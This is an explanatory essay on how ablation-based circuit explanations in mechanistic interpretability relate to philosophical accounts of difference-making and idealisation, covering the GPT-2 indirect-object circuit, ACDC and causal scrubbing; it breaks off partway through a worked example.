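# Minimal causal explanations of model behaviour: causal relevance or pragmatic simplification

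## What an ablation-based explanation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers a trained network produces between input and output, and try to work out which parts give rise to a particular behaviour, and how. Even a small language model has too many parts for a person to follow at once, so researchers have to select which ones to study. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that outcomes in general have so many causal pathways that a complete explanation would be a burden, so explaining an outcome means distilling its causes.

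Interpretability researchers often explain a model's behaviour by picking out a small set of its parts, disabling the others and checking whether the behaviour persists. If it fully or mostly persists, they treat the small set as the explanation and leave out the rest of the network. It is less clear what justifies this omission, and two researchers who run the same experiment can use its result to make quite different claims.

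### Components and the running sum

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for example from a name to the last word, ten words later. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. A component's activations are the numbers it produces on a given input.

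No component overwrites the vector. Each one reads the current vector, computes an output and adds that output back in, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update for layer *k* in two steps:

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ₋₁ is the total entering the layer, and Attnₖ is the combined output of the layer's heads. Because every layer repeats these two steps, the final vector is the sum of the input vector and the outputs of every head and MLP. The model converts this final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

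Each head's output is a separate term in a sum, but one head's contribution is hard to isolate. Later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so removing an early head also changes what the later ones compute. A normalisation step also rescales the vector before components use it, so the weight of each contribution depends on the others.

An explanation can also use units other than heads and MLPs. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole network as a causal graph from input to output. The researcher chooses the nodes, each of which can be an entire layer, a single neuron (one number in a vector), a group of neurons, or a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any neuron.

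### A behaviour is a dataset and a metric

Researchers in this area define a behaviour narrowly, by choosing a set of inputs and a number to measure on them. An example used throughout the literature comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification.

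Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main metric was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The model gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

The choice between those two metrics affects which parts of the network count as relevant. Suppose a head raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount. The logit difference stays the same, but "Mary" becomes more probable, so the head looks irrelevant only if we measure logit difference. The choice of dataset matters too, because a head that does nothing on 15 templates may have a substantial effect on a sixteenth. A claim that a component does not matter is therefore incomplete unless it specifies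 the metric and the inputs.

### Ablation, interchange and circuits

To ablate a component is to replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, and then to let the rest of the network run as usual. A transformer has no "off" setting for its parts. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, an ablation must write something in the component's place, whether zero, an average or a value from some other input. Write *f* for the network, *M* for the metric and *S* for the components under study. The effect of *S* on input *x* is then

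effect of S = M(f(x)) − M(f(x) with S replaced)

If the effect is large, the behaviour depended on *S* for that input. Researchers are tempted to leave *S* out of the explanation when the average effect over the dataset is near zero.

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation with one saved from a run on a second input. Suppose the second input has "Anna" where the first has "Mary". If inserting one head's activation from the second run into the first makes the model answer "Anna", that head was carrying the name. Ablation could have shown that the head matters to the answer, but not what it contributes.

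A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues ablate every node outside the circuit and take the network's resulting predictions as the circuit's own input-output function. Their circuit for the indirect-object task contains 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

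The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identify are 18% of the model's 144 attention heads. They report a figure of 1.1% because they count pairs of a head and a position in the sentence, since a head may matter at one word and nowhere else. Neither figure includes the MLPs, which are a large part of the network and which they left running while testing the heads. When they separately tried removing all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their result is therefore that the 26 heads perform the task with the MLPs in place, which is a weaker claim than that the heads perform it alone.

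### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation supports two claims about a set of components. The set is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists with that set alone. In practice, both come in degrees. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the metric lost when the set is ablated. If removing a group of heads cut the average logit difference from 3.56 to 0.89, the group's necessity score would be 0.75. Their sufficiency score measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the set is ablated.

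The test for sufficiency is the harsher of the two because it removes nearly everything. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on protein sequences, sets every component to zero except the hypothesised circuit and checks whether the target behaviour still appears. The result can depend heavily on the details of the procedure. In the version that *Through the Looking Glass* uses, each remaining component computes its output from what the other remaining components have written, so a head that relied on a deleted head also fails. Barez and colleagues also describe a gentler version, which runs the network on an uninformative input and pastes in the circuit's activations from an informative one. This test is easier to pass because the pasted activations may already contain work done by components outside the circuit.

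A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it, and vice versa. Suppose two heads each copy the right name to the output, and either one is enough. Removing one changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient as long as the rest of the network is intact. If the task instead needs both heads, each is necessary but neither is sufficient.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that four language models use to handle animacy, roughly the distinction between living and non-living things. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives, to below 0.1 in every model. But the circuits that could sustain the behaviour alone were often large and spread out. A researcher looking for "the few parts that matter" could therefore report either the 20 connections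 whose removal eliminates most of the behaviour or the often much larger set that can sustain it alone, and sound ablations would support either report.

### Leaving out and falsifying

An explanation can simplify by omission, leaving something out, or by distortion, misdescribing it. In *SIDEs*, a paper on how to judge explanations of machine-learning models, Sullivan (2024) illustrates the difference with the London Underground map, which omits most of the city and distorts winding tunnels by drawing them as straight lines. Philosophers of science call deliberate distortion idealisation.

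Idealisation need not make an explanation worse. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas, and it treats the gas as particles that do not interact. Real particles do. At low pressure and high temperature, however, their interactions make almost no difference to the relation between the four quantities, and physicists can check this. They can put the interactions back as a series of corrections,

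pV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

where B and C depend on the forces between the particles. In a thin gas n/V is small and the corrections all but vanish. At high pressure they do not, and physicists turn to other laws, such as van der Waals's.

Sullivan contrasts this with a case that went badly. In 2021 the Dutch health institute, RIVM, had a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads travel only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed the cut-off because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. The cut-off was a problem because it altered the comparison between roads and farms that people were using the model to make. Falsehood alone cannot be the fault, since both models contain a known falsehood. Applying the same cut-off to both sources might have been crude but fair.

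In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorted scientists' reasons for idealising into three categories, which Rohwer and Rice explain with examples in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013). Galilean idealisation distorts a problem to make it solvable, and scientists intend to remove the distortion once mathematics or computers allow. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causal factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. Its distortions are permanent because they mark what is irrelevant. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists such as weather forecasters keep several incompatible models of one thing because no single model meets all their aims. The gas law is a standard example of minimalist idealisation. The nitrogen cut-off, which RIVM introduced to save computation, looks Galilean.

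Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind of idealisation to the list, for models of hypothetical situations that do not aim to represent any actual system. Philosophers also disagree about how far scientists must be able to undo an idealisation before relying on it. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the usual standard is too strict and that scientists have other legitimate ways to check an idealisation.

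An ablation-based explanation lists some heads and omits the others. The evidence for the list comes from a distorted network, in which the ablated heads output, for example, a fixed average instead of what they would have computed. That network is a false model of the real one in much the way that a gas without interactions is a false model of a real gas. It is disputed whether the distortion is as harmless as it is in the gas model.

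### "These few heads do the task"

Someone who asserts this sentence after a successful ablation might mean that the other heads do not matter to the task, or that we may ignore them for now because the few give us what we need. Wang and colleagues use language that fits each reading. They describe circuits as "a useful abstraction" for connecting a model's components to concepts people understand, and they say that their 26 heads complete "the bulk" of the task. But they also say that a good circuit should contain all the nodes the model uses for the task, which would leave nothing relevant outside it.

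The choice of reading matters mainly because circuits seldom reproduce behaviours exactly. Barez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Suppose a later experiment finds a 27th head that adds 0.1 to the logit difference. The claim that heads outside the circuit do not matter would be slightly wrong, but the claim that we may ignore them would still hold if 0.1 is too little to affect what the explanation is used for.

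Three views of what justifies the omission follow from this. The first, which owes most to the philosopher Michael Strevens, holds that an explanation may omit or distort only what makes no difference to the behaviour, so the sentence is true only if the other heads make no difference. The second holds that an explanation is a simplification chosen for a purpose, and may leave out heads that do make a difference if it serves the purpose well without them. The third, which Saphra and Wiegreffe call causal abstraction, holds that a coarser description can be an exact causal account in its own right, provided the effects of interventions on it match the effects of corresponding interventions on the network.

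## The view that an explanation should keep only what makes a difference

Almost everything near an event has some physical influence on it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, imagines a sultan who dies of poisoned wine while a very heavy courtier stands nearby. The courtier's gravity pulls on the molecules involved in the poisoning, so without him the death would have differed in some microscopic detail. Yet nobody would list him among its causes. Strevens argues that this is because we want to know what made a difference to whether the sultan died, and the courtier's gravity affected only exactly how he died.

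Language models raise the same problem. Almost every attention head adds something to the residual stream and so has some influence on the exact logits. An explanation of those exact values could leave out almost nothing. But if the aim is to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", many heads may turn out to have influenced the output without making a difference to that preference. Omitting them would then shorten the explanation without losing anything relevant.

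### Removing and loosening

Strevens sets out his account most fully in his book *Depth* (2008). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he takes the facts about causal influence from physics and then works out which of those influences matter to a given event.

The procedure begins with a causal model, a set of true statements that together entail the event. In one of Strevens's examples, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball. The model states where the prince and the jar were, how fast he threw the ball, that nothing got in the way, and that by the laws of physics a ball thrown like that will hit a jar in that place hard enough to break it.

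The derivation must also follow the causal process that produced the event, a condition Strevens calls causal entailment. Suppose that horns always sound at the same time on both sides of the Bosphorus, each calling out the troops on its own shore. We can infer from the European horn that the Asian troops will assemble, because the timing never varies. But those troops can't hear the European horn, so the inference corresponds to no causal process, and that horn doesn't belong in the explanation of why they assemble. The same condition blocks a logical trick that would make any event a cause of any other. Someone could replace "the vizier poisoned the wine" with two statements, "a courtier sneezed" and "either the courtier did not sneeze or the vizier poisoned the wine". These entail the poisoning only when taken together, but no physical process corresponds to that inference.

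The next step is to take out each statement and check whether the others still entail the event. Writing *M* for the model and *e* for the event, a statement *m* stays only if

M entails e, but M without m does not entail e.

Removing a statement is different from denying it. A model without the statement about gravity leaves the strength of gravity open, rather than describing a world without gravity. Gravity might then be strong enough to bring the ball down before it reaches the jar. It no longer follows from the model that the jar breaks, so the statement about gravity must be kept in the explanation.

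A statement the explanation needs may still contain needless detail, so Strevens also makes such statements less specific. Suppose the model gives the ball's weight as exactly 2 kg. Without any statement about weight, the ball might weigh 2 g and leave the jar intact. But "between 1 kg and 10 kg" is enough for it to follow that the jar breaks (the upper limit is there because somebody has to throw the ball). So the ball's approximate weight made a difference, but its exact weight did not. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens calls the result an explanatory kernel and holds that it consists entirely of difference-makers.

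Strevens limits the 2007 version to deterministic processes. A network with fixed weights meets this condition, because it computes the same logits every time it gets the same input.

### Cohesion

Loosening can go too far. "Either a rock or a sonic boom hit the bottle" still entails that the bottle broke, and it is less specific than a statement about the rock alone. Strevens rules out this statement by requiring cohesion, which means that the processes a loosened statement covers must be close neighbours in their underlying physics. A statement can therefore cover throws of both a 2 kg ball and a 3 kg ball, but not both a rock and a sonic boom. The finished explanation must balance cohesion against generality and accuracy.

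An explanation of a network could violate this requirement too. Suppose a model answers some sums by recalling them and others by calculating. "It recalls or calculates the answer" would cover every case, but it lumps together two mechanisms, and Strevens would want an explanation of each. It is harder to say how similar two mechanisms must be for one explanation to cover both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics raise the same difficulty about physics and ask whether any science has a principled measure of similarity. The philosopher Angela Potochnik also questions whether scientists care about cohesion. The Lotka-Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together, apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies. By Strevens's standard, an explanation this broad is shallow when it stands alone, yet the biologists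 who use the equations seem content with it.

Strevens answers that scientists often put part of the causal story into a framework, meaning they presuppose it and explain only the rest. Wang and colleagues use something like a framework for their 26-head circuit, since they presuppose the MLPs' contribution. Strevens could accept the circuit as an explanation within that framework, while holding that a deeper explanation would include how the MLPs make their contribution.

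### Why a falsehood can be informative

The procedure removes statements, whereas an idealisation adds a false one. Strevens reconciles the two by holding that a good idealisation is false only about factors that make no difference. The usual example is the ideal gas law's assumption that particles do not interact. Such a falsehood does not harm the explanation, and it can also be informative. A physicist who sets the interactions to zero marks them as irrelevant, while one who never mentions them may have forgotten them. Replacing a head's activation with a fixed average could likewise mark the head as irrelevant, but this would be misleading if the head does make a difference.

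Elgin and Sober (2002), whom *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes, use a looser standard. They call an idealisation harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference" to the predicted effect, so a model can ignore factors whose effects are real but small. Leaving out a head that adds 0.1 to a logit difference of 3.56 would probably be harmless in their sense. Whether the head passes Strevens's test depends on the event being explained. The 0.1 made no difference to whether "Mary" got the higher logit, because the margin was wide, but it did make a difference to the margin being exactly 3.56.

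### Interventions and relevant details

The philosopher James Woodward defines difference-making by experiment instead of by entailment. On his account C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability, where an intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only by way of C. A good explanation then answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the electric field around a long, evenly charged wire, whose strength is

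E = λ / 2πrε₀

where λ is the density of charge, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Changing the charge or bending the wire into a loop would change the field, so charge and shape belong in the explanation. Painting the wire would not, so its colour doesn't.

Ablation is roughly this kind of intervention, so Woodward's account suits interpretability well. But it justifies fewer omissions than one might expect. A component counts as a cause if even one intervention on it changes the behaviour, and a researcher could change the logits by setting almost any head's output to an enormous value. Under Strevens's procedure, an explanation could omit the same head, or at least the details of what it did, if the behaviour followed from the statement that the head's output was in its usual range. Franklin-Hall and Weslake make the related criticism that Woodward's account seems to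 favour the most detailed explanation, because that explanation will always answer the most what-if questions.

Philosophers who study mechanisms have also argued about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver held that Hodgkin and Huxley's original model of the nerve impulse was only a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels opening and closing in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery. Critics replied that leaving details out can improve an explanation. Craver and Kaplan (2020) respond by defending the norm that only relevant details improve an explanation, and they try to say when it has enough of them.

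"Relevant" is hard to define here. The forces between individual atoms make some difference to some feature of almost any chemical process, so if every such factor counted as relevant, an explanation could never stop at the level of molecules. Relevance is easier to define in interpretability research, because the researchers' choice of metric and inputs already determines which effects count.

### LIME as an idealisation

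In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using black-box models for high-stakes decisions. According to Sullivan, her reason was that explanations of such models "must be wrong". The best-known methods for explaining these models are LIME and SHAP, which score the features of an input by how much they contributed to a decision. For a refused loan, LIME fits a simple linear equation that approximates the black box on similar cases, then reports the features that matter most in the equation, such as high debt. SHAP uses a method from game theory to divide responsibility for the decision among the features.

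In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) calls a version of this charge the rationalisation objection. LIME's equation computes its answer differently from the model it approximates, and sometimes gives a different one, so critics conclude that it can only rationalise the decision. Fleisher accepts both premises, but he replies that scientists gain real understanding from idealised models that misrepresent their targets, so neither a similar algorithm nor perfect agreement is necessary. In Sullivan's terms, he treats feature-importance methods as minimalist idealisations, because they simplify, identify difference-makers and focus on one causal pattern in the black box.

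This shows that a false explanation can be a good one. It leaves open whether LIME's falsehoods concern only things that make no difference, and Sullivan objects that Fleisher never checks. Fleisher argues that these methods are meant to achieve minimal idealisation, but they could all fail to achieve it.

### Sullivan's rules

To check whether a method has succeeded, a researcher needs a rule, and Sullivan derives three candidates from Strevens. Let *b* be the black box, *e* the simpler model that explains it, *X* the set of input features and *I*ₑ the features that *e* treats as irrelevant.

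- **Map:** b(x) = e(x) for every input x. The two models always give the same output.
- **Elimination:** b(X − Y) = b(X) for every Y ⊂ Iₑ. Taking away any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the black box's decision unchanged.
- **Prob:** P(rule(x)) > t for every x. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Map is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't test which features the black box used. A simpler model could match the black box on every input and still reach its answers in a different way, much as the European horn predicts what the Asian troops will do. Elimination does test the features, but only for one decision at a time. A method can pass on some decisions and fail on others, so each decision needs its own test.

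LIME and SHAP fail the map condition. In a comparison Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Both LIME and SHAP could meet a probabilistic version of the condition if the threshold were low enough, and that might suffice for finding bugs or bias. But a person refused a loan may want the actual reason, which can differ from the most probable one. Sullivan also thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low to support a causal claim.

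Sullivan knew of no experiment that captured elimination. The indirect evidence was unfavourable, since Slack and colleagues (2020) had produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature. Their manipulated cases could also score well on agreement, so Sullivan suggests that a minimal idealisation may have to satisfy both map and elimination. She concludes that LIME and SHAP fail if the ideal is causal. They might still succeed under another ideal, for instance as members of a group of models that each capture one aspect of the black box. Such a group might be harder to manipulate, because Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME did not work on SHAP.

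### Ablation as an elimination test

By then, interpretability researchers had been doing something close to elimination on the internal components of networks. Let *X* be GPT-2 small's 144 heads instead of a set of input features, and let *I*ₑ be the 118 heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. Then b(X − Y) is the behaviour with the heads in *Y* ablated, which researchers can measure directly.

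The match is imperfect. Sullivan's rule covers every subset of the irrelevant parts, but ablating all 118 heads together tests only one of 2¹¹⁸ subsets (about 3 × 10³⁵). If one head outside the circuit raises the logit difference by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, ablating both may change nothing, even though ablating either one alone would. Effects can also cancel when they are averaged over sentences. A head that raises the logit difference on half the sentences and lowers it equally on the other half has no average effect, even though it makes a difference to every sentence.

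Ablation also replaces a value where Strevens would remove a statement. Setting a head's output to zero is like assuming that there is no gravity, whereas his procedure would leave the strength of gravity unspecified. Strictly, removing the statement about a head would require the behaviour to survive any output from that head, and few heads could pass because an enormous output would usually disrupt the behaviour. A better equivalent is to loosen the statement to "its output is one that it produces somewhere in the dataset". Resampling ablation tests this loosened statement by replacing the head's output with the one it produces on another, randomly chosen input. If the behaviour survives on nearly every draw and every input, the result comes close to Sullivan's elimination rule with a probability threshold. Causal scrubbing extends the idea to every replacement that a hypothesis implies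 is harmless.

### Whether networks contain explanations

Elimination tests make sense only if there is a fact about which components a network relies on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the stronger claim that trained networks contain explanations of their own behaviour and that researchers can extract them. They argue that a network that performs well on unseen data must have learned regularities from its training data. The network encodes these regularities as computations over learned representations, and those computations produce its outputs. They call an idealised account of these computations the ur-explanation.

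On one account, a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, if deleting that information makes the model worse at its task, and if patching the information into another run can make the model process an input that lacks the property as if it had it. Ablation can test the effect of deleting the information, and interchange interventions can test the effect of patching it.

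This picture lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, as Sullivan's map rule does. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps in between to match as well. If sᵢ stands for the activations that the explanation gives for layer *i*, and xᵢ for the network's own, then

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i, for inputs from the chosen distribution.

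LIME's equation has no layers to compare, so it could not qualify however well it predicted the outputs.

If Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, there are facts about what makes a difference in a network, but it doesn't follow that the true explanation is short. A complete copy of the network would match every activation, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to leave anything out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people understand it. But they accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and they offer no argument for their conjecture that people can understand all, or at least most, of what matters in a network's behaviour.

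They also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's purposes, including how much precision the interpreter needs. Strevens can accept that our interests determine which event we want to explain, because once we have picked one, what made a difference to it is a matter of fact. The need for precision is harder for him to accommodate. Suppose two researchers study the same behaviour on the same inputs, and the first drops a head that the second keeps, because the first can tolerate more error. The first researcher has then chosen what to leave out according to her purpose, and her explanation is a useful abstraction.

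### Why the omitted details do not matter

The philosophers Batterman and Rice (2014) object that even a correct list of difference-makers is incomplete, because an explanation should also show why the omitted details do not matter. A standard example from physics concerns a fluid's critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the distinction between liquid and gas disappears. Near that point, very different fluids behave alike, and they also behave like magnets near the temperature at which magnetism vanishes. Physicists explain the similarity with a technique called renormalisation, which shows that it depends on a few general features, such as symmetry and the number of dimensions, and that most physical details are irrelevant to it. For Batterman and Rice, naming the shared features does not explain the similarity unless one also shows that everything else is irrelevant.

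A defender of Strevens could answer that renormalisation is a more mathematical form of his procedure, since it also discards what makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this reply and finds a difficulty with cohesion. Magnets and fluids differ greatly in their fundamental physics, yet renormalisation gives them a common explanation. The defender might have to look for cohesion in the more abstract features they share.

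The defender could also say that Batterman and Rice have changed the question. Someone who asks why magnets and fluids behave alike needs to know why their differences don't matter. But an explanation of why one jar broke needs no separate account of why the jar's colour is irrelevant, because Strevens's derivation already shows that it is. If the breaking follows from statements that don't mention the colour, no colour could have prevented it.

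This reply is weaker for neural networks, because ablation doesn't supply a derivation. After a successful test, a researcher knows that most of the behaviour survives without 118 heads on sentences from 15 templates, but she doesn't know why, so she can't say which other sentences would make one of those heads matter. Physicists can say when the details left out of the gas law will matter, because they know that the corrections grow as the gas becomes denser. In some cases researchers might get a comparable result from a network's weights. If a head can write to the residual stream only in directions that no later component reads and that don't affect the logits of the two names, it follows that the head is irrelevant on every input, apart from a possible effect through the normalisation step.

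## How circuits and causal scrubbing test for irrelevance

Two projects from 2022 show how researchers test a network's components by elimination. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested which attention heads matter to the indirect-object task. *Causal Scrubbing*, also from Redwood, extended the test to what each component computes. The models in both studies are very small by today's standards, but later work on circuits still uses their methods and examples.

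### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the output directly. They ran the model on a sentence from the task, then replaced what one head sends to the logits with what it sends on a matching sentence that contains three unrelated names. They call this path patching. Unlike an ordinary interchange intervention, it changes the head's output only along chosen routes, so it can distinguish a head that affects the logits directly from one that works through other heads. They then looked for earlier heads that influence the ones they had found, and so on back towards the input.

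Patching three late heads sharply reduced the logit difference. These heads, called name mover heads, attend to a name and copy it to the output. To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens the head favoured most. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

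A head that copies names could just as well copy "John" as "Mary". Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) reduce the name movers' attention to "John". They attend to the second "John" and pass on which name is repeated and where it first appeared, and the position has a larger effect than the name.

Nine earlier heads detect the repetition. Some attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which normally continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "Dursley" has appeared once, they help the model follow a second "Durs" with "ley". In this circuit they help mark a position instead, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. To test what the signal contains, they patched in altered position information from the repetition-detecting heads, which lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed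 the repeated name but kept its position, the effect was less than 8% as large.

The other ten heads fit this explanation less well. Two negative name movers attend to names and lower their logits, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model to hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. The researchers found the remaining eight when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They call these backup name movers, and suggest that the model learned to compensate because its training included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network.

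Someone who ran only that ablation might have concluded that the three name movers hardly matter. The effect is not limited to this task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), from DeepMind, reports that when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appears to take over its function.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

When Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole, they set the other heads to their averages over sentences with three different names, because an average over the task's own sentences would still carry the fact that one name appears twice. Write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and F for the average logit difference. Their three criteria are:

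- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| is small for every set of heads K in the circuit. The circuit and the model must stay alike when both lose the same heads.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)| is large. Once K is gone, losing v as well must make a difference.

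The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of that difference. Faithfulness is the closest of the three criteria to Sullivan's elimination rule, but used alone it favours a simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built without the backup and negative heads. That circuit's gap was only 0.1, although it leaves out ten heads that the researchers had good reason to include.

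The completeness test shows that the simpler circuit omits the backup heads. If we remove the name movers from both the circuit and the full model, the model's backup heads take over copying the name. The circuit has nothing left to copy it, so it performs much worse than the model.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Their full circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. They then searched for damaging sets by adding one head at a time to maximize the gap, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about as badly under this search. The damaging sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what these sets had in common.

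So on their strictest test, something outside the circuit matters to the task, at least once certain heads inside it are removed. This counts against reading the result as a complete list of difference-makers and, less strongly, against the claim that the circuit completes "the bulk" of the task.

All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some with an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test lets the researcher choose which other heads to remove first. A backup head passes because of what it does after the name movers are removed, even though it does not normally move the name to the output. Strevens's procedure, applied to one ordinary run of the model, might well leave it out. Woodward would have more reason to keep it, since he cares about what would happen under interventions.

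Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to construct sentences that should confuse the model. The circuit identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, which meant both names were repeated. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also found the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", a pattern that never occurs in the original templates and that their analysis does not cover.

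### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long time. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that automates the step in which researchers remove connections one by one.

The researcher still chooses the behaviour and decides how finely to divide the network. She also supplies ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs on which the behaviour is absent, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts at the output and works back. At each component it tries removing every incoming connection in turn, by giving that connection the value it has on the corrupted input. It then measures how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, usually by KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match. If *G*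 is the full model, *H* the circuit so far and *H′* the same circuit without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

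The inequality is a rule for deleting connections, with a tolerance, τ, that the researcher sets. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit. The tolerance applies to each connection separately, so thousands of deletions that each change the output by slightly less than τ could add up to a large change. ACDC's test of each connection therefore doesn't show whether the deleted connections are irrelevant together, and the finished circuit needs a separate test.

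Other choices affected the result too. On two tiny transformers that other researchers had built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it used corrupted inputs but recovered the right circuit at any threshold when it used zeros instead. On the indirect-object task it did worse with the logit difference than with KL divergence, and in one experiment the order in which it tried the connections changed the outcome.

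For most tasks, Conmy and colleagues had to judge ACDC by whether it recovered already published circuits, which may themselves contain parts that do nothing. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested several of these circuits statistically. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

### Testing what the components compute

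ACDC returns a list of connections, but a researcher still has to work out what the connected components do. Wang and colleagues had devised a separate experiment for each group of heads. In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes the whole explanation in a standard form, and a program derives the experiment from it.

Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as three things:

- a graph *G* of the network, whose nodes are computations and whose edges show which computations feed into which
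- a simpler graph *I*, the interpretation, whose nodes are things a person can understand, such as "is this number greater than 3?"
- a correspondence *c*, which matches each node of *I* to a node of *G* and preserves the edges between them.

The hypothesis treats any node of *G* without a counterpart in *I* as unimportant, so the program applies resampling ablation to it. The program also replaces activations at the important nodes, but only with activations from inputs that have the same value of the hypothesised feature. If a component represents only whether a number is greater than 3, its activations for 5 and 8 should be interchangeable.

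This tests more than which heads the model can do without. Replacing the important activations is roughly Strevens's step of making a statement less specific, since it tests whether the exact number matters or only whether it is greater than 3. Redwood uses real activations as replacements, rather than zeros or averages, because it takes "doesn't matter" to mean that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it.

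### A worked example

Redwood illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Components A, B and C feed into D, which produces the output. Suppose a researcher thinks that A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. On this hypothesis, neither C nor the third number matters.

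The program picks a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes". It then works back from the output:

1. D should give the same answer on any input for which the answer is "yes". The program draws one, (8, 0, 4), and uses it in place of the reference input.
2. On (8, 0, 4) the first check succeeds and the second fails. A can therefore take its activation from any input whose first number is greater than 3, and B from any input whose second number is not. The program draws (4, 1, 9) for A and (2, 3, 5) for B. For C it can use anything, and it draws (1, 7, 2).
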